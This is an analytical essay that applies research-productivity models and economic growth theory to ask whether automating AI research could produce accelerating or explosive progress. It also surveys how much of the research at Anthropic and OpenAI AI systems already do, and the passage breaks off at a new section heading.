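For the economy as a whole, the output is total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. From 1948 to 2014 it grew by 1.41% a year, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives an r of 0.32 and a β of 3.1. With that β, each time productivity doubles, the economy needs almost nine times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

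Jones's β of 0.2 for chips, with λ = 1, makes r equal to 5, whereas r was far below 1 for the economy. Ideas got harder to find in both cases.

The figure for the economy is also less reliable than it looks. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of college-educated men. When Erdil and colleagues tested whether this series affected productivity, they couldn't rule out zero effect (p = 0.13). The two series rose so closely together that 67 years of data gave only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. It's more likely that this count of researchers measures research effort poorly than that research doesn't raise productivity.

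### Estimates for software and AI

For software other than chess, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress per field, too little data for ordinary statistics. So they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. Their starting range was wide, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37. They measured effort by the number of authors publishing in each field.

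| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

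All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges extend below 1. The exception, SAT solvers, has the weakest data. Its doubling time comes from a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs rather than how much compute.

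Eth and Davidson also compared rates of progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4.

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* added language models and measured effort by the number of published papers. Its central estimates for three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, at 1.89, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09), and the range for reinforcement learning is 0.38 to 2.71.

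Counting papers in one subfield misses ideas that come from elsewhere. The Transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", which draw heavily on work in computer vision. If the wider research community has grown more slowly than the subfield, a broader count would give slower growth in effort and so a higher r. Chan and colleagues point out other possible errors in both directions. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Compute also grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the apparent returns may be due to compute, and correcting for that would lower r.

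Ho and Whitfill also measured effort using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, their estimate of its share of research spending, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of effort growth gives an r of 0.96.

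Measuring research effort by papers gives an r of 1.89 for language models, while measuring it by OpenAI's staff and computing power gives 0.96. Neither measure is clearly better, because papers don't count people who train models without publishing, and OpenAI's inputs don't include the academic research it uses. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI adds research labour while compute stays fixed, all their estimates could fall to a third of their value, which would put them all below 1.

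Most of these estimates use the compute needed to train a model. Tadepalli argues that the compute needed to run one is more relevant, because it determines how many automated researchers fit on the same chips. The best direct evidence comes from the prices of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. After removing the effect of better hardware, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. Because the data cover few models and a short period, Tadepalli gave this estimate half the weight in an average with three estimates based on training, which came to about 2.5-fold a year. Combined with staff growth of about 2.4-fold, that average gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

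One of the four figures in this average is only 9% a year, because it leaves out every innovation whose benefit grows with the scale of training. Without that figure, r would be about 1.26. This debatable choice about what counts as progress changes the result from clearly above the threshold to barely above it.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of r differ partly because researchers disagree about the numerator, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain per year. The 95% range for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to yearly gains from 6.3-fold down to 1.8-fold.

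In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to larger models. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the gain as about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives an estimate at the other end. His best guess is tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he says he might give a different number on another day.

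The table shows what these rates imply for r if research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. It also includes the 3.5-fold estimate for all stages of training from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
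| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 0.90 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2.10 |

Epoch AI's 80% range alone would put r anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6.

Some of the disagreement is about method. One common approach fits a line through AI models that reach the same score with less and less compute. There are often only a handful of such models, and some of these lines have implied gains of 30,000-fold a year. Statistical models use more data but need stronger assumptions. Ho writes that one of his own papers treated every company's software as equally good at any given time, and that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

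The estimates also cover different things. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments leave out better training data and anything done after the initial training. Ho thinks better data may account for most of the progress. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer software would be about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that, but better data might. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train, though that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

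An estimate of r that counts gains from better data should also count the effort that went into the data. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data. If this spending has grown faster than both staff and chips, combining a tenfold yearly gain with a measure of effort that counts only staff and chips would overstate r. The r of 2.1 in the table is probably too high for this reason, although the missing data make it hard to tell by how much.

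Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, a much older model, gives a more moderate figure. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this amounts to a two- to fivefold gain a year. With effort tripling each year, r would be between 0.6 and 1.5.

The growth in effort is uncertain too. If effort grows only as fast as OpenAI's staff, a threefold gain in efficiency gives an r of 1.3 instead of 1. Tadepalli also cites growth of 23% a year in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which would make r greater than 5. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether growth accelerates, accounting for 45% of it. But those simulations limit growth in effort to between 1.9-fold and 3.2-fold a year. If the slower growth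 of the whole sector were a better measure, growth in effort could matter just as much.

### The objection from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, argues from diminishing returns against an intelligence explosion. As researchers use up the easy ideas, each further improvement takes more work, so he sees little reason to expect a machine to keep improving itself at an accelerating rate.

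The premise is well supported. Ideas have become harder to find in chips, farming and the economy as a whole, and the central estimates of β for AI are close to 1. But as Eth and Davidson argue, diminishing returns slow growth only if they outweigh the growth in research labour. An automated research team, unlike a human one, might double in size when its software doubles in efficiency.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, a millionfold increase, and the industry needed 18 times as much research to keep up the pace. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, it would also have risen a millionfold, and progress would have accelerated enormously. In the American economy, by contrast, productivity rose about 2.5-fold from 1948 to 2014 while research effort rose almost 30-fold, so effort that grew only in proportion to productivity would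 have been far too little to sustain that growth.

Thorstad's objection therefore holds if improvements to AI software get harder to find as quickly as they do in the economy as a whole, but not if they get harder to find as slowly as they do for chips. Most estimates for AI fall between the two and close to 1, so the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle the argument. The reply to Thorstad also has a weakness, because it assumes that more efficient software brings a proportionate increase in useful research.

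### Can r stay the same?

A forecast that uses past estimates of r assumes that improvements will keep getting harder to find at the same pace. Physical limits mean that the pace can't stay the same forever.

How soon r starts to fall is what matters for the next few years. Suppose β is 1 and r starts at 1.4. If r never changed, growth would be about nine times as fast after eight doublings of efficiency. If r instead fell by 0.05 with each doubling, it would reach 1 after the eighth. Growth would then be only three times as fast as at the start, and it would slow down after that. A few years of data on AI progress would hardly be enough to distinguish a constant r from one that falls this slowly.

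Eight doublings is a lot, but AI software has improved by more than that before. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, which is about nine and a half doublings. We can't tell from this how much room for improvement is left.

A sudden increase in research effort could also lower r. Past estimates of r come from a period when teams and chip stocks grew two- or threefold a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands of people. The Jones model sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough researchers it allows nearly unlimited progress in a few minutes. Ho and Whitfill consider this implausible because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time to run. They describe an alternative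 model by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the quality of existing software limits how much progress extra researchers can make. This model avoids the problem, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

Returns can also rise for a while when researchers find a new approach. The neural network had this effect on Stockfish, and Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may have sped up algorithmic progress in language models. Estimates based on a decade of data average over such breakthroughs and the slower years between them. If automated researchers were good at refining known methods but poor at finding new ones, these estimates would overstate their returns.

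## How does the share of research work done by AI change the growth?

Estimates of r describe what would happen if AI did all the research, the assumption Eth and Davidson start from. People still do some of it. If AI makes the rest much faster, the human part takes up a growing share of the total time, and further improvements in AI matter less.

### The work that AI can't do

Imagine a research project that takes people a year. AI then takes over a share f of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does it s times as fast. The human part still takes 1 − f of a year and the AI part takes f/s, so the whole project goes faster by this factor:

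1/((1 − f) + f/s)

By Amdahl's law, if AI works ten times as fast as people, a project goes 1.8 times as fast when AI does half of the work and 3.6 times as fast when it does 80%. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would go only five times as fast, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before.

With f fixed, improving the AI adds less and less speed. At f = 0.8, raising s from 1 to 2 makes the project 67% faster, raising it from 10 to 20 makes it 17% faster, and raising it from 100 to 200 makes it only 2% faster. Exponential growth requires the speed of progress to double whenever capability doubles, but with f fixed the speed approaches a limit. Once AI's part takes almost no time, the exponent φ returns to 1 − β, its value for a fixed human team without AI. The team progresses several times as fast as it did without AI, but it still can't sustain exponential growth.

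Raising f, the share of work done by AI, raises the limit on overall speed. If AI does its share instantly, going from 80% to 90% of the work doubles the overall speed from 5 to 10 times the original. Going from 90% to 95% also doubles it, as does going from 98% to 99%. Each doubling requires halving the share of work that people still do.

Most of the gain therefore comes when AI does nearly all of the work. AI that does half of the work instantly only doubles the pace, so a modest speed-up today doesn't rule out a very large one when AI does 99%. But the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

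### When cheap work makes up for scarce work

Research teams have some freedom to change the proportions of the different kinds of work they do, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that research needs them in fixed proportions. If code takes almost no time or money to produce, researchers can build several versions of a tool and compare them, instead of spending a week deciding which to build. The extra AI work then replaces some of the scarce human judgement.

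The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how far this can go. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains the extremes with everyday goods. More left shoes are useless without more right shoes, which is the case of σ = 0. Butter and margarine can replace each other, so their σ is high. Economists cover the whole range with one formula, which they call CES production (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). If people divide their time in the best way, research output rises by this factor:

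(f s^(σ−1) + 1 − f)^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes s^f, which economists call Cobb-Douglas production. The table shows how much research output rises when AI takes over 80% of the work.

| AI's speed at its 80% of the work | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.61 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 17 | 40 |
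| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 34 | 250 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 62 | no limit |

The three columns are fairly close in the first row and differ fiftyfold in the third. When AI is only about ten times as fast as people, it is hard to tell a σ of 0.61 from a σ of 1 by measuring research output, even though the two lead to very different growth later.

Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on any field, from cancer treatment to software design, depends on the same three quantities: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

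Nobody has measured σ directly for AI research. Tadepalli takes a central value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. Similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67. These values draw on estimates of how easily machines replace workers across the economy, which may not apply well to an AI laboratory.

Kwa uses more direct evidence from an AI lab, Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as they had before AI agents. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, so that they could at most double their other work by giving it all their time. If code and other work had to go together in fixed proportions, they would have no use for more than twice as much code. The eightfold increase therefore rules out fixed proportions (σ = 0).

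Low values of σ above 0 are possible but strange. At σ = 0.3, AI would have to make coding 114 times as fast per hour, and staff would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. At σ = 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times as fast per hour and take up 17% of their time. Kwa finds anything more extreme than this second case hard to believe and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

This evidence is useful, but it depends on the additional code being about as valuable as the old code. Kwa finds it plausible that some of the new code is wordier or does things nobody would have bothered to program by hand. If every program had doubled in length without doing anything more, the remaining increase would still be fourfold, which is too much for σ = 0. A large amount of nearly useless code would weaken the conclusion more. The estimate also concerns coding and all other research work. The tasks that AI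 still can't do after several more years may be much harder to work around.

### How large a share is enough?

If σ is 1, AI can sustain exponential growth while people keep doing part of the research. Let L be the number of human researchers, and let A stand for the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies. Cobb-Douglas production then gives the following research effort, leaving out constants:

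R = L^(1−f) A^f

The Jones model makes dA/dt equal to R^λ A^(1−β). With a fixed human staff, putting in this expression for R gives:

dA/dt = kA^(1−β+λf)

The exponent φ is now 1 − β + λf, so AI's contribution counts only in proportion to f. Growth is exponential when φ = 1, which means:

f = β/λ = 1/r

Two standard equations give the required share, f, for each value of r, so this is a derivation and not an empirical estimate. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2, which requires an f of 0.83, to 1.9, which requires only 0.53. If r is below 1, f would have to exceed 1, so no amount of automation is enough.

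If r = 1.9 and λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 17% longer than the last when f is 0.3, and 17% less time when f is 0.8. In this example, growth changes from slowing down to accelerating well before AI does all the research work.

These thresholds are values of f, the percentage by which research effort rises when the amount of AI labour rises by 1%. They are not comparable with the share of code that AI writes, because AI could write every line of code and f could still be low if code were a small part of what limits research. The shares that companies report also depend heavily on what they count. Two shares from Anthropic, neither of which measures f, differ widely. Its AI writes over 80% of the company's code but completed only 26% of its research and development work with just high-level supervision in August 2026.

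Spending is a better guide to f, because under Cobb-Douglas production a company that divides its budget efficiently spends a fraction f of it on AI labour and the rest on people. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data and different uses of compute, which would make such estimates possible. Even then, a budget may reflect temporary shortages of chips or people.

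The threshold of 1/r is also somewhat optimistic. With f at 0.5, a millionfold increase in AI labour would raise research effort a thousandfold with no additional people. That seems implausible if people still have to choose the research questions and check the results. Cobb-Douglas production may be a reasonable approximation for a tenfold increase in AI labour, but not for one this large.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) contains an early proof that, under Cobb-Douglas assumptions, partial automation can be enough for growth to reach infinity at a finite date. In the paper's example, machines do part of the research and part of the production of goods, and the economy uses some of its output to build more machines. When machines do half of each kind of work and β is 0.5, growth reaches infinity at a finite date if doubling the stock of ideas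 raises output by more than 41% with the same machines and workers. The feedback comes partly from the growing number of machines, whereas the derivation of 1/r keeps the number of chips fixed.

### If automation continues

The result changes if σ is below 1, which Aghion and colleagues consider the natural case. In their model, if σ were above 1, accumulating machines would produce explosive growth even without further automation.

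With σ below 1, research effort is eventually limited by the input that is hardest to expand. Economists know this from Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in the 1960s. When factories become more productive and hairdressers don't, manufactured goods get cheaper and haircuts take up a growing share of spending. The slow sector then has more influence on overall economic growth. In AI research, human judgement could be the slow input.

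Aghion and colleagues find that a one-time increase in the share of research tasks done by machines raises the level of technology. It doesn't change the long-run growth rate, provided that ideas get harder to find. Under Cobb-Douglas production, the same increase would raise the growth rate permanently.

But if machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, the higher growth rate can last. Suppose they take over half of the remaining tasks every year, so the automated share rises from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and then 94%. Each year, a fixed team of 100 researchers has half as many tasks to cover as the year before, so twice as many people can work on each one. As long as machines are plentiful, this has much the same effect as a growing staff.

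If λ and β are both 1, efficiency then doubles every year with σ = 0 and quadruples every year with σ = 0.5. Growth is exponential in both cases, even though the number of people is constant and research always needs them. The growth rate doesn't rise because, in the model, automation continues at a fixed pace set by assumption.

### What if AI progress sets the pace of automation?

Tadepalli's model instead lets the share of tasks done by AI depend on AI progress itself. The model also avoids a weakness of the Jones equation, in which enough mediocre researchers can always replace one genius.

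The model separates two effects of AI progress. Capability, written α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research labour AI supplies on those tasks per unit of compute. The model includes only inference compute, so it does not account for any shortage of compute for experiments. It also holds the numbers of chips and people fixed.

The next table gives total research output under this model with σ = 0.61, as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

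| AI labour, compared with the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, output moves down a column and approaches the value at the bottom. In the 50% column, increasing AI labour a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000 times the human staff, raises output by only about a third, because the people who do the remaining tasks can't keep up.

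If capability improves and efficiency doesn't, output rises along a row but also reaches a limit. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, the whole workforce is equivalent to eleven times the human staff, so total output can't exceed 11, however many tasks AI learns to do. Each new task spreads the same AI labour more thinly. Once AI can do more than about 91% of tasks, output is higher if people go back to doing some of the tasks AI can also do. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to growth in the population of automated researchers, which learning new tasks doesn't increase.

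The bottom row gives the most that research can produce at each level of automation. As a multiple of the human staff's own output, this ceiling is:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0, the formula gives the limits from Amdahl's law, which are 2 at 50% automation and 10 at 90%. With σ = 0.61, these limits rise to about 6 and 370, because plentiful work on automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of human work. The limits are very sensitive to σ. Across the usual range of estimates, from 0.5 to 0.67, the limit at 90% automation goes from 100 to about 1,000.

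### Two conditions for lasting acceleration

To find out whether growth accelerates, Tadepalli compares how fast AI labour and the ceiling rise as the technology improves. Let A now be the general level of AI technology. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). Growth keeps accelerating on fixed chips and with a fixed staff only if both of these hold:

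λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

The efficiency condition requires AI labour to grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If we measure A by efficiency, η is 1 and the condition becomes λ > β, or r > 1, as before. The capability condition requires the ceiling to rise fast enough to do the same. The ceiling rises by μ/(1 − σ)% for each 1% rise in A, so a higher σ makes the condition easier to meet.

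In the long run, research effort grows only as fast as the slower of efficiency and capability, so an excess of one can't make up for too little of the other. The exponent φ approaches 1 − β + λm, where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ). If the slower of the two exactly balances the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth settles at a constant rate and is exponential.

For example, if λ = 1, β = 0.8 and η = 1, then r is 1.25 and the efficiency condition holds. If σ is 0.61, μ has to exceed 0.31, which means each tenfold gain in efficiency must at least halve the share of tasks that only people can do. If σ is 0, μ has to exceed 0.8, and each tenfold gain must shrink that share by a factor of more than six. With σ at 0.61 and μ at only 0.2, φ ends up at about 0.71, so growth slows even though r is above 1.

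In this model, AI never does every research task. The human share might fall from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, and growth could still keep accelerating. The important question is how quickly that share shrinks, which is easier to study today than the effects of full automation.

The weak point is the assumption that μ stays constant. AI may take over routine work quickly and then make little progress on tasks such as deciding whether an unexpected result is important. If some tasks resist automation, μ eventually falls to zero and growth slows. AI could instead learn to do everything, in which case human work would no longer limit research and only the efficiency condition would remain. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that efficiency is more likely than capability to fall short, but they don't cover full automation.

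The model may also underestimate what a very capable AI could do. If AI chooses research directions better than the best human scientists, this only raises efficiency on that one task in the model. But better choices could make all the other work more useful, because fewer experiments would be wasted. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which some forecasts expect.

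### Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the speed of automation using a broader model. It treats the economy as a network in which research in one sector can make research in others more productive. For instance, better software can help chip designers, and better chips can help software researchers. Economic growth also funds more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

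According to Davidson and colleagues, this result holds even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues treat this as indirect evidence that such tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion. The finding shows that an explosion is possible in principle, but not that automation in real laboratories is fast enough.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes infinite within six years, assuming that AI does all software research and 5% of other research. This shows how much a little automation elsewhere can add to complete automation in software. The simulation does not test whether automating 5%, or even 50%, of software research would be enough to produce such growth.

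Even complete automation may not accelerate growth. In the models described so far, a task stops being a bottleneck once machines take it over and become more productive at it. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which some essential tasks improve very slowly, whether people or machines do them. They note that computers had become about a hundred billion times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants had improved only modestly and faced physical limits, and economic growth had not accelerated. In AI research, an AI system could supervise a training run without shortening it. The run would then limit the pace of research, just as human work does in Amdahl's law.

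Ideas would also keep getting harder to find after full automation. Human scientists have to spend longer learning as knowledge accumulates, but Aghion and colleagues say an AI system that can absorb much more of it may avoid that problem.

### Why a rising share can cause a temporary acceleration

While AI is taking over research, progress can accelerate for years even if the feedback is too weak to sustain the acceleration. Suppose a laboratory doubles its human staff every year, and λ and β are both 1. Without AI, its algorithmic efficiency would double every year. Now suppose AI does half of the work in the first year, 75% in the second, and 87.5% from the third year onward. If AI does its part instantly and σ is 0, research effort becomes two, four and then eight times what the staff could do alone.

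| Year | Share of work done by AI | Efficiency at year's end without AI | Efficiency at year's end with AI | Gain during the year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 3 | 3-fold |
| 2 | 75% | 4 | 11 | 3.7-fold |
| 3 | 87.5% | 8 | 43 | 3.9-fold |
| 4 | 87.5% | 16 | 107 | 2.5-fold |
| 5 | 87.5% | 32 | 235 | 2.2-fold |
| 6 | 87.5% | 64 | 491 | 2.1-fold |

Efficiency starts at 1 in both cases. Over three years, AI raises the yearly gain from the old twofold rate to almost fourfold. The gain then drops back towards twofold, although AI still does seven eighths of the work and does it instantly.

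The growth rate falls because research effort increases eightfold only once. The laboratory finds the easier ideas sooner, then needs the additional effort to find the harder ones that remain. After that, efficiency keeps rising exponentially only because the human staff keeps growing. The laboratory stays about three years ahead of where it would have been without AI, but its long-run growth rate is no higher.

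A higher σ could change the outcome, depending on r. Under Cobb-Douglas production, growth would still fall back to one doubling a year if r were exactly 1, as in the example. If r were above 1, the same increase in AI's share would keep the growth rate higher for as long as the staff kept doubling. If f also exceeded 1/r, growth would keep accelerating even after the staff stopped growing. The first three years could look much the same in each case, so rising growth rates during rapid automation are weak evidence that acceleration will last.

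The example shows one way that the growth spurts Cunningham and colleagues expect could happen. The share of work that people still do halved in years 2 and 3 and then stopped falling, so the end of this spurt would already be visible in year 4.

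## How much of AI research do AI systems do now?

Forecasting how automation will change the growth of AI capability requires a figure for the share of research that AI already does, and AI companies have published several. In August 2026, AI did none, 26% or more than 90% of the research and development work at Anthropic, depending on how independently it had to work for a task to count.

### Four ways to count

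Suppose a research project used to take 40 hours: 20 to write the code, 10 to design the experiment and 10 to interpret the results. AI now writes all the code in one hour, and people do everything else as before. The share of the project that AI does is then:

- 100% by lines of code
- 33% by tasks, if coding, design and interpretation count as one task each
- 50% by the working time that people used to need, or about 5% by the hours that people and AI now work (1 hour out of 21)

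The share by value is harder to work out than the share of lines, tasks or hours. The project needs both the code and the idea to produce anything, so one could credit either with the whole result. Economists avoid this problem by asking how much output would rise with slightly more of one input. The f in the growth equations is a share by value in this sense.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that no single measure is enough and propose that companies track several, including how researchers divide their time, how many researchers the company employs, how it divides its compute, and how much of its research spending goes to capital instead of people. These measures are easier to interpret together. For example, if AI writes a growing share of the code but researchers spend as long on coding as before, the company is probably getting extra code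 without saving much work.

The tasks involved in AI research also change as AI does more of the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect people to spend more time checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. Other tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, may disappear if AI systems have other ways to share results with each other.

### Lines of code

According to Anthropic's records, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative, since the records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other software rather than people. At Google, AI wrote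 about half of new code by early 2026, according to figures cited by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, though the two companies may count differently.

AI can write a high share of the lines without having taken over that share of the work engineers did before. Anthropic's code output per engineer is up about eightfold since 2024, so about seven eighths of the current output is additional. Anthropic doesn't credit up to a fifth of the current lines to Claude, and those lines could amount to 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024.

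Much of this additional code may be worth less than the code people wrote before. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code.

Some of the additional work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. If we count by human working time, the fixes add four years to AI's share. But Anthropic cites them as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so they were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

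In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work, and said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. If both figures refer to working time, these additional tasks made up about 16% of all their work. Excluding them lowers Claude's share from 60% to roughly 52%.

A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because AI changes what work a company does. The survey suggests that this problem was modest in 2025, but it is probably larger now that engineers merge much more code.

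### Tasks

To count tasks, one needs a list of them and a rule for deciding when AI has done one. Epoch AI proposed both in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations. Its list has more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5. The top three levels are:

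- **3, collaborates:** AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together.
- **4, leads:** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.
- **5, autonomous:** AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic applied this scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). By its count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. At least 64% of the work was therefore at level 3, where AI does large parts but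 people still direct it closely.

Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the 26% as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level supervision. That sounds more independent than level 4, which allows a person to correct the AI along the way.

The rise from 1% in March to 26% in August is fast, but it doesn't mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 when AI crosses a threshold. If many tasks were just below that threshold in March, a moderately better model could have moved a large share of them to level 4 at once. The figure could keep rising quickly or stall, depending on how close the remaining tasks are to the threshold.

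Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and the total also depends on how much weight each task gets. Asking staff doesn't necessarily solve this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey on the use of Claude provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size, framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers.

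Records of individual tasks show that AI still needs supervision. At Anthropic, 76% of Claude's sessions on the most open-ended coding problems succeeded without corrections in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents also succeed more often than they did in January. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work can still save most of the day, but someone has to monitor it to notice the problem.

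### Working time and spending

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, or about 76% of the combined working time.

An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, however. The agent might finish a day's work in that hour, or spend it on an approach that the researcher then discards. Agents' share of working time can therefore differ greatly from their share of tasks. According to Anthropic, it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If they ran around the clock, they would work 90,000 eight-hour days every day. Alongside 5,000 people, a number chosen for illustration, they would account for about 95% of all working time, but Claude led 26%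 of the work that month.

Spending is a better guide to f. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research staff was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. Assuming a researcher costs $3,000 a day, AI makes up a sixth of the combined cost at the median and 70% at the 90th percentile. The true shares are probably lower, since OpenAI presumably pays less than customer prices to run its own models. This crude calculation suggests that for most researchers, f is still well below the share of code that AI writes, though perhaps not for the heaviest users.

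We can't tell from the 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding models how large that share is now. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. But chips running coding agents aren't available for experiments, so OpenAI evidently thinks the agents' work is worth giving up some capacity for experiments.

### Can AI decide what to try?

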